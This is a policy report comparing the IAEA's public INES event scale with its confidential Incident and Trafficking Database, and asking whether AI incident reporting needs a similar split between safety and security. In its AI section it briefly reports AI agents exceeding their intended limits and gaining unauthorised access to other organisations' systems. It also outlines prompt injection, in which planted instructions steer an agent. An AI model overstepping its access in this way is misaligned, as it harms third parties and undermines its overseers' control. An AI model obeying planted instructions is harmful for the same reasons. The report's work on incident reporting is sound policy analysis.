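# Separate reporting of nuclear safety events and nuclear security incidents, and whether AI needs the same split

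## Safety, security and the two nuclear reporting systems

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation that has promoted the peaceful use of atomic energy since 1957, runs two systems through which countries report problems with nuclear or other radioactive material. Governments use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to rate an event's safety significance from 0 to 7 for the public. They report stolen, smuggled, lost or dumped material to the Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB). Participating governments can read ITDB reports, a few international bodies can read parts of them, and everyone else gets only statistics.

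Governments and AI companies are now working out how to report failures of AI systems and attacks on them. The two nuclear reporting systems suggest a simple rule, that accidents should be reported publicly and thefts and attacks confidentially. Nuclear practice is more complicated, and some of the complications are directly relevant to AI.

### Safety and security

The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022) defines nuclear safety as maintaining proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, so that workers, the public and the environment do not face undue radiation risks. A cooling pump failure at a power station is a safety matter even if the backup pump starts at once and nobody receives any radiation, because the plant has lost one of its layers of protection.

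Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or intentional unauthorised acts that involve radioactive material or the places that hold it. The theft of a van carrying a radiation source for inspecting welds is a security matter, even if the source stays sealed in its container and harms nobody.

The same event can fit both definitions. Safety is about consequences, "whatever the cause", while security is about what somebody did or tried to do. The IAEA concedes in the same glossary that there is no exact distinction between the terms. If the thief opened the container and burned his hands, or if a saboteur broke the pump, the event would be both a security incident and a safety event.

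The ITDB covers all material "out of regulatory control", which includes material that has been lost, stolen, illegally held, wrongly disposed of, or found where no authority was supervising it. Of the 147 incidents that states reported in 2024, the IAEA (2025) counted three as likely to be related to trafficking or malicious use and 123 as unrelated to either, and it had too little information to classify the other 21. The share likely to be related is larger over the whole life of the database, at 359 of 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025, or nearly 8%, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). This limits the ITDB's value as a precedent for keeping attacks confidential, because most of what it keeps confidential is carelessness.

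### Reporting and publication

People debating incident reporting often confuse who must be told about an event with who may read about it. Reporting means telling an authority or another designated recipient, while publication means making information available to everyone. A newspaper can publish news of an accident that no operator reported, and a regulator can withhold from the public a report that the operator was legally required to send.

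Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power. They treat who submits and receives reports as one design decision, and what the recipient does next as another. The recipient may share the information with selected parties, disclose it, order an audit or take regulatory action. Wei and Heim use "confidential" to mean that the reporter's name stays hidden, whereas the Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB) restricts access to the record itself. A demand for "confidential reporting" can therefore mean protecting the person who reports or protecting the facts, and a system can do one without the other.

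INES is a scale for informing the public about nuclear and radiological events. The IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) describes it as a communication tool and states that the exchange of ratings is "not a formal reporting system". Each country decides what its operators must tell the regulator. According to *Event Scale*, published by the American regulator, the NRC, nuclear plants are not required to rate their events on INES. The NRC has instead committed to send the IAEA a rating itself when an event reaches Level 2 or attracts international public interest. INES therefore depends on national reporting rules for the facts behind its ratings.

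The ITDB, by contrast, exists mainly so that governments can inform one another. Each participating state names a point of contact, an official who gathers facts from police, customs and regulators at home and sends them to the IAEA. The official may pass other countries' records only to colleagues with a "need to know", meaning those whose nuclear security duties require the information.

Use of INES is voluntary, and joining the ITDB does not oblige a state to report anything, according to the IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023). In 2025, only 34 of the 145 states participating in the ITDB reported incidents. They reported 236, many more than the year before, but the IAEA attributed the increase to late reports of older events, in an announcement that Energy Jobline reprinted as *IAEA Database* (2026). The published totals don't show whether a state that reported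 nothing had no incidents or chose not to disclose them.

Reporting to these two systems is voluntary, but states have separate treaty duties, for example under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and an entry in the ITDB does not fulfil them. Official contact points exchange urgent messages around the clock on a restricted IAEA website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). USIE covers emergencies caused by accident, negligence or deliberate act. This matters to the comparison with AI because it means nuclear authorities already use one restricted channel for both safety and security emergencies when speed counts.

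### The two systems side by side

The two systems differ in openness because they were meant to solve different problems. In the 1980s, several accidents at nuclear facilities drew international media attention, and governments lacked a consistent way to tell a worried public how serious an event was. Experts convened by the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency designed INES in response, modelling it on scales such as those for earthquakes. The ITDB began after the first documented cases of nuclear smuggling, in the 1990s, led member states to ask the IAEA for help. It was chiefly for officials trying to trace material across borders.

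The details below come from the agency's manual and guidelines and from the 2026 announcement. Information on the current reach of INES comes from the IAEA's web page *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*. NEWS, the Nuclear Events Web-based System, is the IAEA's public page of recent events.

| | INES | ITDB |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | To tell the public promptly and consistently how significant an event is for safety | To help states exchange information on material out of regulatory control and to identify threats and trends |
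| **Start date** | 1990 | 1995, with records of incidents from 1993 onward |
| **What is reported** | Civil events that matter for nuclear or radiation safety; the IAEA asks for those at Level 2 and above and those that attract international public interest | Theft, smuggling, illegal possession, loss, unauthorised disposal, discovery of uncontrolled material, failed attempts, and scams |
| **Who reports** | National officers; almost 80 states have appointed them | National points of contact; 145 states take part |
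| **Who can read it** | Anyone can read the event description and rating; only registered experts can read the technical documents | Participating states, except for details that the reporting state holds back; INTERPOL and some other international bodies have limited access |
| **What the public sees** | Individual events from the past 12 months, on NEWS | Totals and other aggregate statistics |

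Both systems disclose some information and withhold some. INES national officers explain the basis of a rating on a form that the public does not see. The ITDB's terms of reference include giving the media reliable basic information about trafficking "when appropriate". The public can look up a particular reactor event and read what happened, but can learn only the number of thefts.

### What the terms mean for AI

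Writers on AI also use the words "safety" and "security", often loosely. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) says that people sometimes cause confusion by treating the two terms as interchangeable. Four kinds of event need separate names.

- An **AI accident** is harm or near-harm from an AI system that nobody intended. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of a British traffic camera that misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, after which officials fined an unrelated person.
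- **Misuse** is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. The system may work exactly as its developer built it. Wei and Heim mention a financial scam, carried out with the help of general-purpose AI, that took $25.6 million.
- An **attack on a model** is an attempt to tamper with an AI system or get into it without permission. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, describe one method that works on AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read in the course of its task, and so steers it without ever controlling it directly.
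- **Theft of model weights** is the copying of the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has the weights can run the model, given suitable computers, and the developer can no longer control what they do with it.

Theft of model weights looks like the closest AI equivalent to theft of a radiation source, but the comparison is imperfect because weights can be copied. One reason the IAEA gives for reporting stolen material is that it improves the chance of recovery. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a stock check finds nothing missing, and recovering one copy does not rule out others.

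A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, like the failed pump with a working backup. Many near misses receive INES ratings. For AI, Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, while the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "AI incident" for actual harm and calls a potential danger an "AI hazard". Two counts of AI incidents may therefore differ because of the definition alone.

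Misuse is hard to classify as either safety or security. For Pustozerova and colleagues, safety protects outsiders from the AI system and security protects the AI system from malicious outsiders. The $25.6 million scam is then a safety problem, since nobody attacked the AI. Wei and Heim draw the boundary in much the same place, and include the scam in a study that leaves out attacks on AI systems. The nuclear definition of security depends on intent, which would make the scam a security incident. This report follows the nuclear usage because it examines whether the nuclear split would suit AI. An AI security incident here means an attack on an AI system, the theft of one, or its deliberate misuse. People who use different definitions could agree that safety reports should be public and security reports confidential, but still disagree about whether a report on the scam should be public.

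AI incident reporting does not follow the nuclear pattern. The best-known collections, such as the AI Incident Database, filter and publish submissions from the public, and Wei and Heim find that these collections often lack the information needed to learn from an event. Separately, Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the article applies from August 2026, although amendments have postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

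### The question and three answers

AI accidents could be reported in public, and AI thefts, misuse and attacks in confidence, through separate channels. One reason to separate them is that a security report needs details of how the attacker got in, and circulating those details widely can help other attackers until someone fixes the weakness. *When it comes to AI incidents* makes both points, but its preferred option is to keep the OECD's common reporting framework and add fields for security. Its alternative is parallel processes for security incidents.

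Another answer is **one confidential report for everything**. Developers would report both accidents and attacks in confidence to the same recipient, before anyone decides what caused them or what to tell the public. The remaining answer is to **publish everything widely**, including thefts and attacks, so that people outside the companies and governments concerned can judge the risks for themselves.

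Pustozerova and colleagues point to recent incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. From the developer's side this was an accident, but the system's owner had suffered a break-in and might have had no way of knowing at the time that no human attacker was behind it. With separate reporting channels, the developer could honestly report the event as an accident and the owner could honestly report it as an attack, and only one of those reports would be public.

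## How nuclear safety events are rated and published

The Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant on 26 April 1986 until the evening of 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. The case for reporting nuclear accidents openly starts with that delay. People downwind can stay indoors or avoid contaminated milk only if somebody warns them, and without official information they have to rely on rumour.

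### The duty to tell other governments

Five months after the Chernobyl accident, IAEA member states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It took effect in October 1986. It has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a state to report an accident only if it releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for safety in another country. The state must then notify the IAEA and the countries that are or may be physically affected "forthwith", giving the nature and time of the accident and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must promptly follow up with whatever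 it knows about the cause, the size and make-up of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and protective steps. The IAEA passes the notification on to the other parties, its own member states and relevant international organisations, and gives the further details to any of them that asks.

The Convention does not require states to report an accident whose effects stay inside one country, although they may do so voluntarily. Prompted by Chernobyl, it requires governments to notify each other, but it does not require anyone to tell the public. Governments may use the follow-up details freely unless the sender supplied them in confidence. Public information came through INES, which is voluntary.

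### What INES was designed to do

The experts who drew up INES in 1990 built on existing scales from France and Japan, according to the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009). The scale first applied to nuclear power plants. From 1992 it covered any event involving radiation or radioactive material, including transport, and later guidance covered the small sources used in hospitals and industry.

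One of the main concerns of the scale's designers was to separate Chernobyl clearly from all less serious events. The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) argues that if operators and regulators routinely announce minor events, the public learns what the ratings mean and has less reason to suspect a cover-up when something serious happens. The IAEA based this guidance on the experience of countries that use INES extensively, so it is good evidence of what practitioners believe, but it does not measure whether public trust rose.

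### How an event gets its level

Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". Events without safety significance are Level 0. The designers aimed to make each level about ten times as severe as the one below it, so a Level 5 event should be roughly a thousand times as severe as a Level 2 event.

The table gives the main thresholds for harm to people and the environment. A terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion radioactive decays per second, and a millisievert (mSv) is a unit of radiation dose. A common legal limit for workers is 20 mSv a year.

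| Level | Name | Release to the air, as TBq of iodine-131 | Radiation harm that is enough for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | Major accident | More than about 50,000 | None defined |
| **6** | Serious accident | About 5,000 to 50,000 | A few dozen deaths |
| **5** | Accident with wider consequences | About 500 to 5,000 | Several deaths |
| **4** | Accident with local consequences | Tens to about 500 | One death |
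| **3** | Serious incident | None defined | A non-fatal radiation injury, or a dose over ten times a worker's annual limit |
| **2** | Incident | None defined | A worker over the annual limit, or a member of the public over 10 mSv |
| **1** | Anomaly | None defined | A member of the public over the annual limit |

The number of people exposed can raise an event's level even when nobody is injured. If 15 members of the public each receive 20 mSv, the event moves from Level 2 to Level 3 because ten or more people exceeded the dose threshold for Level 2.

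The person rating an event considers three areas of impact and takes the highest level that any of them gives.

**People and the environment.** For large accidents, the rating depends on how much radioactive material escaped. Doses would be a poor guide because a successful evacuation keeps them low even in a severe accident. Some substances do far more harm than others, so the rater converts the amount of each into the amount of iodine-131 that would give the same dose. The conversion factor is 40 for caesium-137 and 10,000 for plutonium-239.

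One worked example in the IAEA manual is a reactor fire that closely resembles the one at Windscale, England, in 1957. The fire released 500 to 700 TBq of iodine-131 and 20 to 40 TBq of caesium-137. Multiplying the caesium by 40 gives 800 to 1,600 TBq, and adding the iodine gives a total of 1,300 to 2,300 TBq, which makes the fire a Level 5 accident.

The area **barriers and controls inside a facility** applies only to sites that hold large quantities of radioactive material. It covers events such as a reactor core melting while the containment building holds the radioactive material in. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is rated Level 5 because the reactor's core was damaged, although little radiation reached the public.

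Nuclear plants have several independent layers of protection, known as defence in depth, so that one failure does not cause an accident. When some layers fail and the others hold, the rater considers how bad the result could have been and how much protection remained. The rater can raise the event's level by one if a single cause disabled several pieces of equipment, procedures were inadequate, or the event revealed a poor safety culture.

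An event that made an accident more likely by weakening defence in depth, but had no actual consequences, can be rated no higher than Level 3 ("serious incident"), even if it nearly led to a catastrophe. The limit is lower when the worst possible outcome is less severe. For instance, if that outcome would be rated Level 4, a near miss can reach only Level 2.

### A detached radiation source

One of the IAEA manual's examples concerns industrial radiographers, who inspect metal parts with gamma rays. They push a small radioactive source out of its shielded container, take the image and wind the source back in. At a petrochemical plant, an iridium-192 source of 1 TBq came loose while it was outside the container. A radiographer noticed when he went back into the area with a radiation meter. The crew kept the area closed and planned the recovery with the national authorities, who helped secure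 the source twelve hours after the discovery.

The rating goes as follows.

1. **Harm to people.** Three people received doses, all below 1 mSv. That is too little for Level 1.
2. **Barriers at a facility.** This area does not apply to a portable source.
3. **Potential danger.** The IAEA gives each radioactive substance a danger value, the amount above which a source could severely injure people if nobody controlled it. For iridium-192 it is 0.08 TBq. Dividing 1 by 0.08 gives a ratio of about 12, which makes this a Category 2 source, and a near miss with such a source can reach Level 2 at most.
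4. **Remaining protection.** Radiographers know that sources sometimes come loose, and they are expected to have plans and equipment for it. The meter check worked and the procedures prevented harmful exposure. For an event of this kind the manual allows a 0 or a 1.
5. **Safety culture.** Nothing suggested a wider problem with how the crew worked, so the final rating is 0.

A similar failure can be rated two levels higher. In Germany in August 2025, a 1.95 TBq selenium-75 source came off its holder during an inspection, and a worker's dose exceeded the annual limit. The IAEA lists the event at Level 2 in *Events*, on its public NEWS page.

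### From the plant to the public page

A recent fault at the Cofrentes nuclear power plant in Spain shows how a safety event is reported. On 1 May 2026, while the reactor was shut down for maintenance, staff closed the eight valves that can seal its main steam lines, but five reopened. When staff tried again, three stayed open. These valves have to close within seconds in an emergency such as a broken steam pipe.

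The operator notified Spain's nuclear regulator, the CSN, on 2 May. Two days later the CSN announced in *Información sobre la central nuclear Cofrentes (Valencia)* (2026) that the event was at Level 0 and under review. On 3 June the CSN raised it to Level 2 in a second notice with the same title. That day, the operator stressed in its own statement that staff could have closed all the valves manually at any point during the event (Central nuclear de Cofrentes, 2026).

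Spain's report to the IAEA, *Inoperability of the main steam lines isolation valves (MSIV)*, gives the full reasoning, and the Laka Foundation, an Amsterdam research group, has kept a copy. The regulator set the basic rating at Level 1 because it judged that the plant could still have isolated the steam lines by other means, though more slowly than its rules required, and because accidents that would have needed the valves were unlikely. It then added a level because the failures had a common cause, so any or all of the eight isolation valves might have failed together. In October 2025 the plant had installed small control valves from a faulty batch, with at least one in each isolation valve.

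A country's INES National Officer, who reviews or assigns ratings on the government's behalf, enters the rating and a description of the event on USIE, the IAEA's restricted portal. The software then posts the information on NEWS automatically, according to the IAEA's 2014 guidance. The IAEA launched USIE in June 2011, while responding to the Fukushima accident, as World Nuclear News' *New IAEA system to streamline communications* reported.

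Urgent alerts go out on USIE rather than NEWS. Each country is responsible for its own ratings, so the IAEA does not correct them before they appear on NEWS. A committee of experts reviews past reports, but only to find where the rating guidance needs to be clearer.

### What reaches the public, and how fast

The IAEA asks countries to report events that are rated Level 2 or higher, or that attract international public interest, within 24 hours if possible. It asks for a provisional rating if the facts are still uncertain.

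Countries often take much longer. In November 2026, the IAEA's public list had 24 events from the previous year. Eleven had ratings: one at Level 1, seven at Level 2 and three at Level 3. The other 13 were unrated reports from Iran, mostly of military strikes. For the rated events, the fastest report took three days, but the median delay was 87 days, so most came too late to be news. In December 2025, South Korea reported a worker's exposure from May 2024. Some delay is unavoidable, because a radiation dose may be discovered only at a routine check.

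National regulators can publish sooner. Spain's regulator reported the Cofrentes valves on its website a month before the report reached NEWS. NEWS is more useful as a common record than as a source of prompt information, and it goes well beyond what the Convention requires. None of the 11 rated events appears to have involved a release that could have crossed a border, so the Convention would not have required any state to notify others.

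### Fukushima and the limits of early ratings

INES ratings describe how serious an event turned out to be. In a severe accident, it can take weeks to gather enough information to judge that.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and its reactors lost cooling. The Japanese regulator gave the accident a provisional Level 4 rating the next day. The rating rose to Level 5 on 18 March, after evidence of core damage, and to Level 7 on 12 April. By then official estimates put the release at 370,000 to 630,000 TBq of iodine-131 equivalent, many times the Level 7 threshold.

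In its 2014 guidance, the IAEA reconstructed what raters could have known in the first days:

- The loss of cooling meant at least Level 3 for defence in depth.
- Nobody knew how far the cores had melted, so the damage inside the plant could have been anywhere from Level 0 to Level 5.
- Nobody knew how much material had escaped, so the impact on people and the environment could have been anywhere from Level 0 to Level 7.

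The event could honestly be rated only as somewhere between Level 3 and Level 7. The IAEA now suggests wording such as "at least Level 3" in such cases, since the public may lose confidence in a rating that keeps changing. It also recommends adding up the releases from all the reactors on a site, because people nearby are exposed to the total.

The slow rating did not delay the emergency response. On 12 March, a month before the accident was rated Level 7, the Japanese government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave. The IAEA tells countries to base protective action on conditions at and around the plant, never on the INES level.

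### Pressure on the ratings

Operators have reasons to want low ratings. Some measure performance by the number of rated events, and the IAEA warns that the more they do this, the more pressure there may be to justify a lower level. It also sees a risk that a regulator may rate an event higher than the facts justify. Its list of good practices includes having the regulator agree to every rating, including levels 0 and 1, and having the operator's raters work independently of the staff who run the plant.

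Critics think some ratings are too low. The Laka Foundation's *Laka releases IAEA-list with (near) accidents in nuclear power stations* points to a fire in a controlled area of Belgium's Tihange plant in 1993 and damaged fuel at Slovenia's Krško plant in 2013, both rated 0. Laka argues that any fuel damage should rank higher because safety depends so much on intact fuel. INES takes account of the extent of the damage and the protection that remained, so two cases of damaged fuel can deserve different levels. Neither case shows that an operator influenced the rating, but both show that ratings involve judgement. Outsiders can challenge that judgement only if the description of the event is public along with the rating.

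Laka also found that only a few of the incidents registered by the Dutch regulator were on the IAEA's list. The Level 2 threshold would explain much of that gap, but it means nobody can use the list to compare countries. The IAEA advises against using INES to compare the safety of plants or countries, because reporting habits differ and serious events are too rare for meaningful statistics.

### The public archive that the IAEA does not keep

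The public can look up a report on NEWS for only a year. After that, a country's INES officer can still give users from that country access to it. The Laka Foundation objects that this prevents nearby residents, journalists and campaigners from following a plant's record over the years. In 2017 the foundation published almost 1,000 reports going back to 1990, and it has kept adding new ones, including the Cofrentes report.

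The IAEA's warning about misleading comparisons is a reason not to rank plants by their number of events. It is a weaker reason to remove the reports from public view, since someone who lives near Cofrentes may want to know what has happened there before. A permanent archive is also practical. The American regulator's public index of its reports, the NRC's *Event Notification Reports*, goes back to 1999.

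### Where operators exchange the details

The industry does not rely on public ratings to learn from its mistakes. The IAEA advises against using INES levels to choose which events to study, because a Level 0 event may hold an important lesson for another plant. Public reports can also lack necessary detail. The Cofrentes report describes a faulty batch of control valves from 2024 but omits the manufacturer's name and the batch number, both of which another operator would need to check its own valves.

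Plants and regulators exchange this kind of technical experience through restricted systems. One is the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS), which the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) run together. It grew out of an earlier system for NEA countries. According to the OECD's *Guidelines for the NEA Incident Reporting System*, that system was meant to circulate "sufficiently detailed information" on significant incidents as soon as practicable, for the benefit of regulators, power companies, manufacturers and safety researchers.

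Full IRS reports stay within the nuclear authorities and industry of the participating countries, and the public gets summaries of the lessons. Countries submitted 246 reports from 2015 to 2017, or about 82 a year from power plants alone, according to PreventionWeb's *Nuclear power plant operating experience from the IAEA/NEA international reporting system*. The published overview groups their lessons under human performance, equipment, and management and oversight. Laka's collection of public INES reports averages fewer than 40 a year from facilities of every kind. The gap means that much of what the industry learns from never appears on NEWS, but it does not prove that secrecy produced the extra reports, because the two systems select events differently.

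The other main channel is the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which power companies founded in 1989 in response to Chernobyl. WANO shares reports on operating experience with its members through a secure website, according to an IAEA network page. The most important reports contain recommendations that members are expected to carry out, and visiting WANO teams check how well they have done so, according to WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)*. WANO therefore keeps its reports from the public but puts fairly strong pressure on its members to act on them. It also supports public reporting of events by co-sponsoring NEWS.

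A WANO official defended that secrecy in World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*. He argued that reviewers can be much more forthright about a weak plant if they know their words will stay confidential. He suggested that WANO could reassure the public by explaining how it works, without publishing its findings. His argument is plausible, but he speaks for the organisation whose work is being judged, and outsiders cannot check how forthright the reviews are because they cannot read them.

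## How nuclear thefts and losses are reported in confidence

WANO keeps its plant reviews private so that reviewers will be frank. A government whose radioactive material has been stolen has a different reason for confidentiality, because the thief, any buyers and others who want the material can read whatever it publishes. The ITDB was created in response to such cases, although most of the incidents in it today do not involve theft.

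### The smuggling cases that led to the ITDB

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left behind large stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, often poorly guarded and with unreliable records. Plutonium can fuel a nuclear weapon, and so can highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) if it is enriched enough.

In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, who worked at a nuclear research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time. The institute's accounts allowed for small losses during processing, so nobody noticed. Police found the uranium by chance when they arrested him at a railway station with neighbours they suspected of stealing batteries.

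In 1994, Russian authorities seized about 3 kg of highly enriched uranium in St Petersburg. German police seized 363 grams of plutonium at Munich airport from a passenger arriving from Moscow, after undercover agents had posed as buyers. That December, Czech police found 2.7 kg of highly enriched uranium in a parked car in Prague. According to Physics Today, no seizure reported to the ITDB since 1994 has involved kilograms of material that might be usable in a weapon.

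John Hilliard, who headed the section that runs the ITDB, told the IAEA Bulletin (2013) that none of the confirmed cases involved enough material for even a crude nuclear weapon. Governments had more reason to worry about material the police had not found. In an annual factsheet on the database, the IAEA (2019) noted signs in some cases that the seized material was a sample from a larger unsecured stockpile.

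The IAEA's governing board asked for a database in March 1995. The stated aims were to assist member states and better inform the public, according to the IAEA's guidelines for points of contact. States began official reporting that August. The agency's safeguards department, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, ran the database at first. A new office for nuclear security took it over in 2003 as part of the response to the terrorist attacks of September 2001.

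In 2000 the national points of contact recommended that the database cover other unauthorised activities as well as trafficking, including accidental movements and contaminated scrap metal. Recording these incidents is useful for security because a lost source may later be offered for sale. In 2012 the participants changed the name from "Illicit Trafficking Database" to "Incident and Trafficking Database" to reflect the wider scope. The same access rules cover all the reports, so a report of a hospital source delivered to the wrong address gets the confidentiality that governments wanted for reports of smuggled plutonium.

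### How a report travels

Suppose a thief drives off in a van carrying a radioactive source for inspecting welds. The company tells the police and the regulator, and one of them tells the country's ITDB point of contact. But police sometimes report a case under investigation only to the judicial authorities, so the IAEA advises points of contact to bring the police into their network beforehand.

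The point of contact then completes an Incident Notification Form, usually online. Part 1 gives the date and place, the type of incident, the material, and whether anyone has recovered it. Part 2 describes what happened, and may include what kind of person was responsible, the motive and the progress of the investigation. The IAEA asks states to leave out personal information about the people involved. It divided the form in 1996 so that a state could share the first part and restrict the second.

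The form also places the incident in one of three groups by its connection to trafficking or malicious use. The ITDB defines trafficking as intentional unauthorised movement or trade, particularly with possible or proven criminal intent. The totals below, from Nuclear Engineering International, cover 1993 through 2025.

| Group | Connection with trafficking or malicious use | Typical incidents | Total |
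|---|---|---|---|
| **I** | Confirmed or likely | Illegal sale, smuggling, use to cause harm, scams | 359 |
| **II** | Unknown | Unexplained disappearance, theft with an unclear motive | 1,120 |
| **III** | Absent or unlikely | Loss, wrong delivery, improper disposal, discovery in scrap metal | 3,147 |

A theft can fall into any of the three groups. If the thief wanted only the van that was carrying a radioactive source, the incident belongs in Group III. If he offers the source for sale, it belongs in Group I. If nobody knows what he wanted, it goes into Group II until the state learns more, so an incident can change groups as the police investigate. Group I also includes incidents in which people sell harmless material as radioactive, because they may also be interested in real radioactive material.

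The IAEA alerts every point of contact to the new report. Participating states receive both parts of the form unless the reporting state has restricted Part 2, in which case other governments see only Part 1 and the IAEA leaves Part 2 out of its analysis. International bodies such as INTERPOL, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime and the World Customs Organization never receive Part 2. They also don't get the detailed analysis that the IAEA prepares for states every two years, because it draws on Part 2.

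Each of the 145 participating states may give direct access to five people, for a maximum of 725. Canada's officials share Group I and II incidents with police, intelligence and border officers, while a smaller circle reviews all incidents for lessons.

The ITDB's terms of reference encourage states to report incidents within 24 hours, but the IAEA says this rarely happens, so the database does not provide prompt warning. For minor incidents involving weak sources or contaminated material, states can send a batch of simplified reports each quarter, though they must report every theft individually.

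*Incident and Trafficking Database*, by East and Siewert, describes how circulating a 2017 report of a stolen device with a radioactive source led two countries to investigate together. Inspectors found the device at an engineering company in the other country and returned it to its owner, and prosecutors charged the company with dealing in stolen goods. The account names neither the company nor the countries. The case is good evidence that officials abroad need to hear about thefts, but weaker evidence that the reports should be secret. A public notice might also have led someone to the device, or it might have prompted the company to hide it.

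The protection is also fairly modest. The IAEA stores ITDB reports as "Restricted Information", a label for material whose disclosure would harm the agency's interests, for instance because it "could cause inconvenience and embarrassment". It stores anything that a state or the IAEA designates as confidential separately. A report can reach up to 725 people in 145 countries, so a government would be unwise to include real secrets, and the form is designed so that it doesn't have to.

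### What the public learns

The IAEA publishes a factsheet on the ITDB each year. In the March 2026 edition, 730 of the 4,626 incidents were thefts or attempted thefts. Almost 55% of those, about 400, took place during authorised transport. In more than 59% of the transport cases, roughly 240, nobody has reported recovering the material.

Transport accounts for a rising share of thefts. The IAEA (2024) put it at 52% of all thefts since 1993 and almost 65% of those in the previous decade. The ten-year share is now nearly 70%. Thefts are still rare relative to the number of shipments. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) gives an IAEA estimate of about 20 million shipments of radioactive material a year, while the ITDB has recorded about a dozen transport thefts a year.

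The figure for unrecovered material is probably less alarming than it sounds. The IAEA said in its 2019 factsheet that authorities recovered most sources in the three most dangerous categories. Most incidents in the two weakest categories had no follow-up report confirming recovery, so some of that material may have been recovered without anyone updating the record. Few of the thieves seem to have wanted radioactive material for its own sake. States have confirmed a link to trafficking in nearly 4% of thefts, fewer than 30 cases in 33 years.

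The 2019 factsheet listed 12 incidents with highly enriched uranium and two with plutonium in Group I, and reported that most traffickers whose motives were known wanted money. It did not give the place or date of any of these incidents. The public can download a data file through the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* page, but it contains only the year, a count for each group, and the total.

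Readers can tell from aggregates like these that transport is a weak point, but they cannot tell which countries or carriers have the problem, or check the IAEA's classification. By late 2012 the ITDB had 419 incidents of unauthorised possession and related crime, the category that then covered most malicious cases. The IAEA later changed its categories, and six years after the 2012 count, Group I had only 285 incidents. The IAEA warns that the old and new figures are not directly comparable. Sorting the old incidents by the new rules would require the records, which the public does not have. This is one reason researchers maintain a rival database from open sources.

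### The treaty and the guidance

The main treaty here is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980. Under Article 5, a state that suffers a theft must take steps to inform, as soon as possible, other states that seem to be concerned. Article 6 requires each party to protect information that it receives in confidence from another party under the treaty (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). States that give such information to an international organisation must take steps to ensure that it stays protected.

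Article 6 also says that the treaty does not require a state to share information if its own law forbids it, or if sharing would endanger the state's security or the protection of nuclear material.

The Early Notification Convention also protects details supplied in confidence, so it is closer to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material than the contrast between INES and the ITDB suggests. The main difference is that the physical protection convention gives states a broad right to withhold information. A state that has suffered a theft can withhold any information that would put its remaining material at risk.

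The physical protection treaty supports only part of the ITDB's confidentiality. It concerns nuclear material, meaning certain forms of plutonium and uranium, and only 14% of ITDB incidents involve nuclear material. The rest mostly involve industrial and medical sources, or contaminated metal. A separate treaty against nuclear terrorism covers radioactive material more broadly and has its own confidentiality article. The IAEA's draft guide *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025) cites that article alongside the physical protection treaty. But the second treaty is about terrorism, which an incident such as a misplaced gauge doesn't involve. For most incidents, confidentiality rests on the terms of reference that the participating states and the IAEA have agreed for the database.

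The IAEA's 2015 guide *NSS No. 23-G Security of Nuclear Information* defines sensitive information as information whose unauthorised disclosure, alteration or loss could compromise nuclear security. It recommends that organisations give access only to people who need the information for their work. The guide mainly covers material still under control, and it recommends that states apply its advice to lost and stolen material only as far as it fits. Still, it is the fullest official account of what can go wrong when security information gets out.

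### Why governments want confidentiality

The clearest reason for confidentiality is to protect investigations. If an undercover officer buys a gram of plutonium from a man who says he can get more, and the government announces the seizure, the seller learns that his customer was a police officer and has time to move the rest. Police faced this kind of situation in the 1990s, since some of the material they seized seemed to be samples. The IAEA guide lists harm to a criminal investigation among the possible effects of disclosure, even at the lowest of its example classification levels.

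A report can also help a thief get in. The guide gives the example of attackers who obtain a site's protection plan and so know the obstacles, the number of guards and how long help will take to arrive. A good incident report may contain much of the same information, such as which alarm failed and how many hours passed before anyone noticed. The site may need months to fix the fault, and other sites may have the same equipment. Leaving out the most sensitive details does not always help, because readers can combine facts that are harmless on their own, such as a carrier's name from one notice and its usual overnight stop from another.

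The material may still be missing. Criminals can learn where to look and what to ask for from a public notice that a strong radioactive source has disappeared near a particular town. A thief who only wanted the van carrying the source may also learn that it is worth more than the van.

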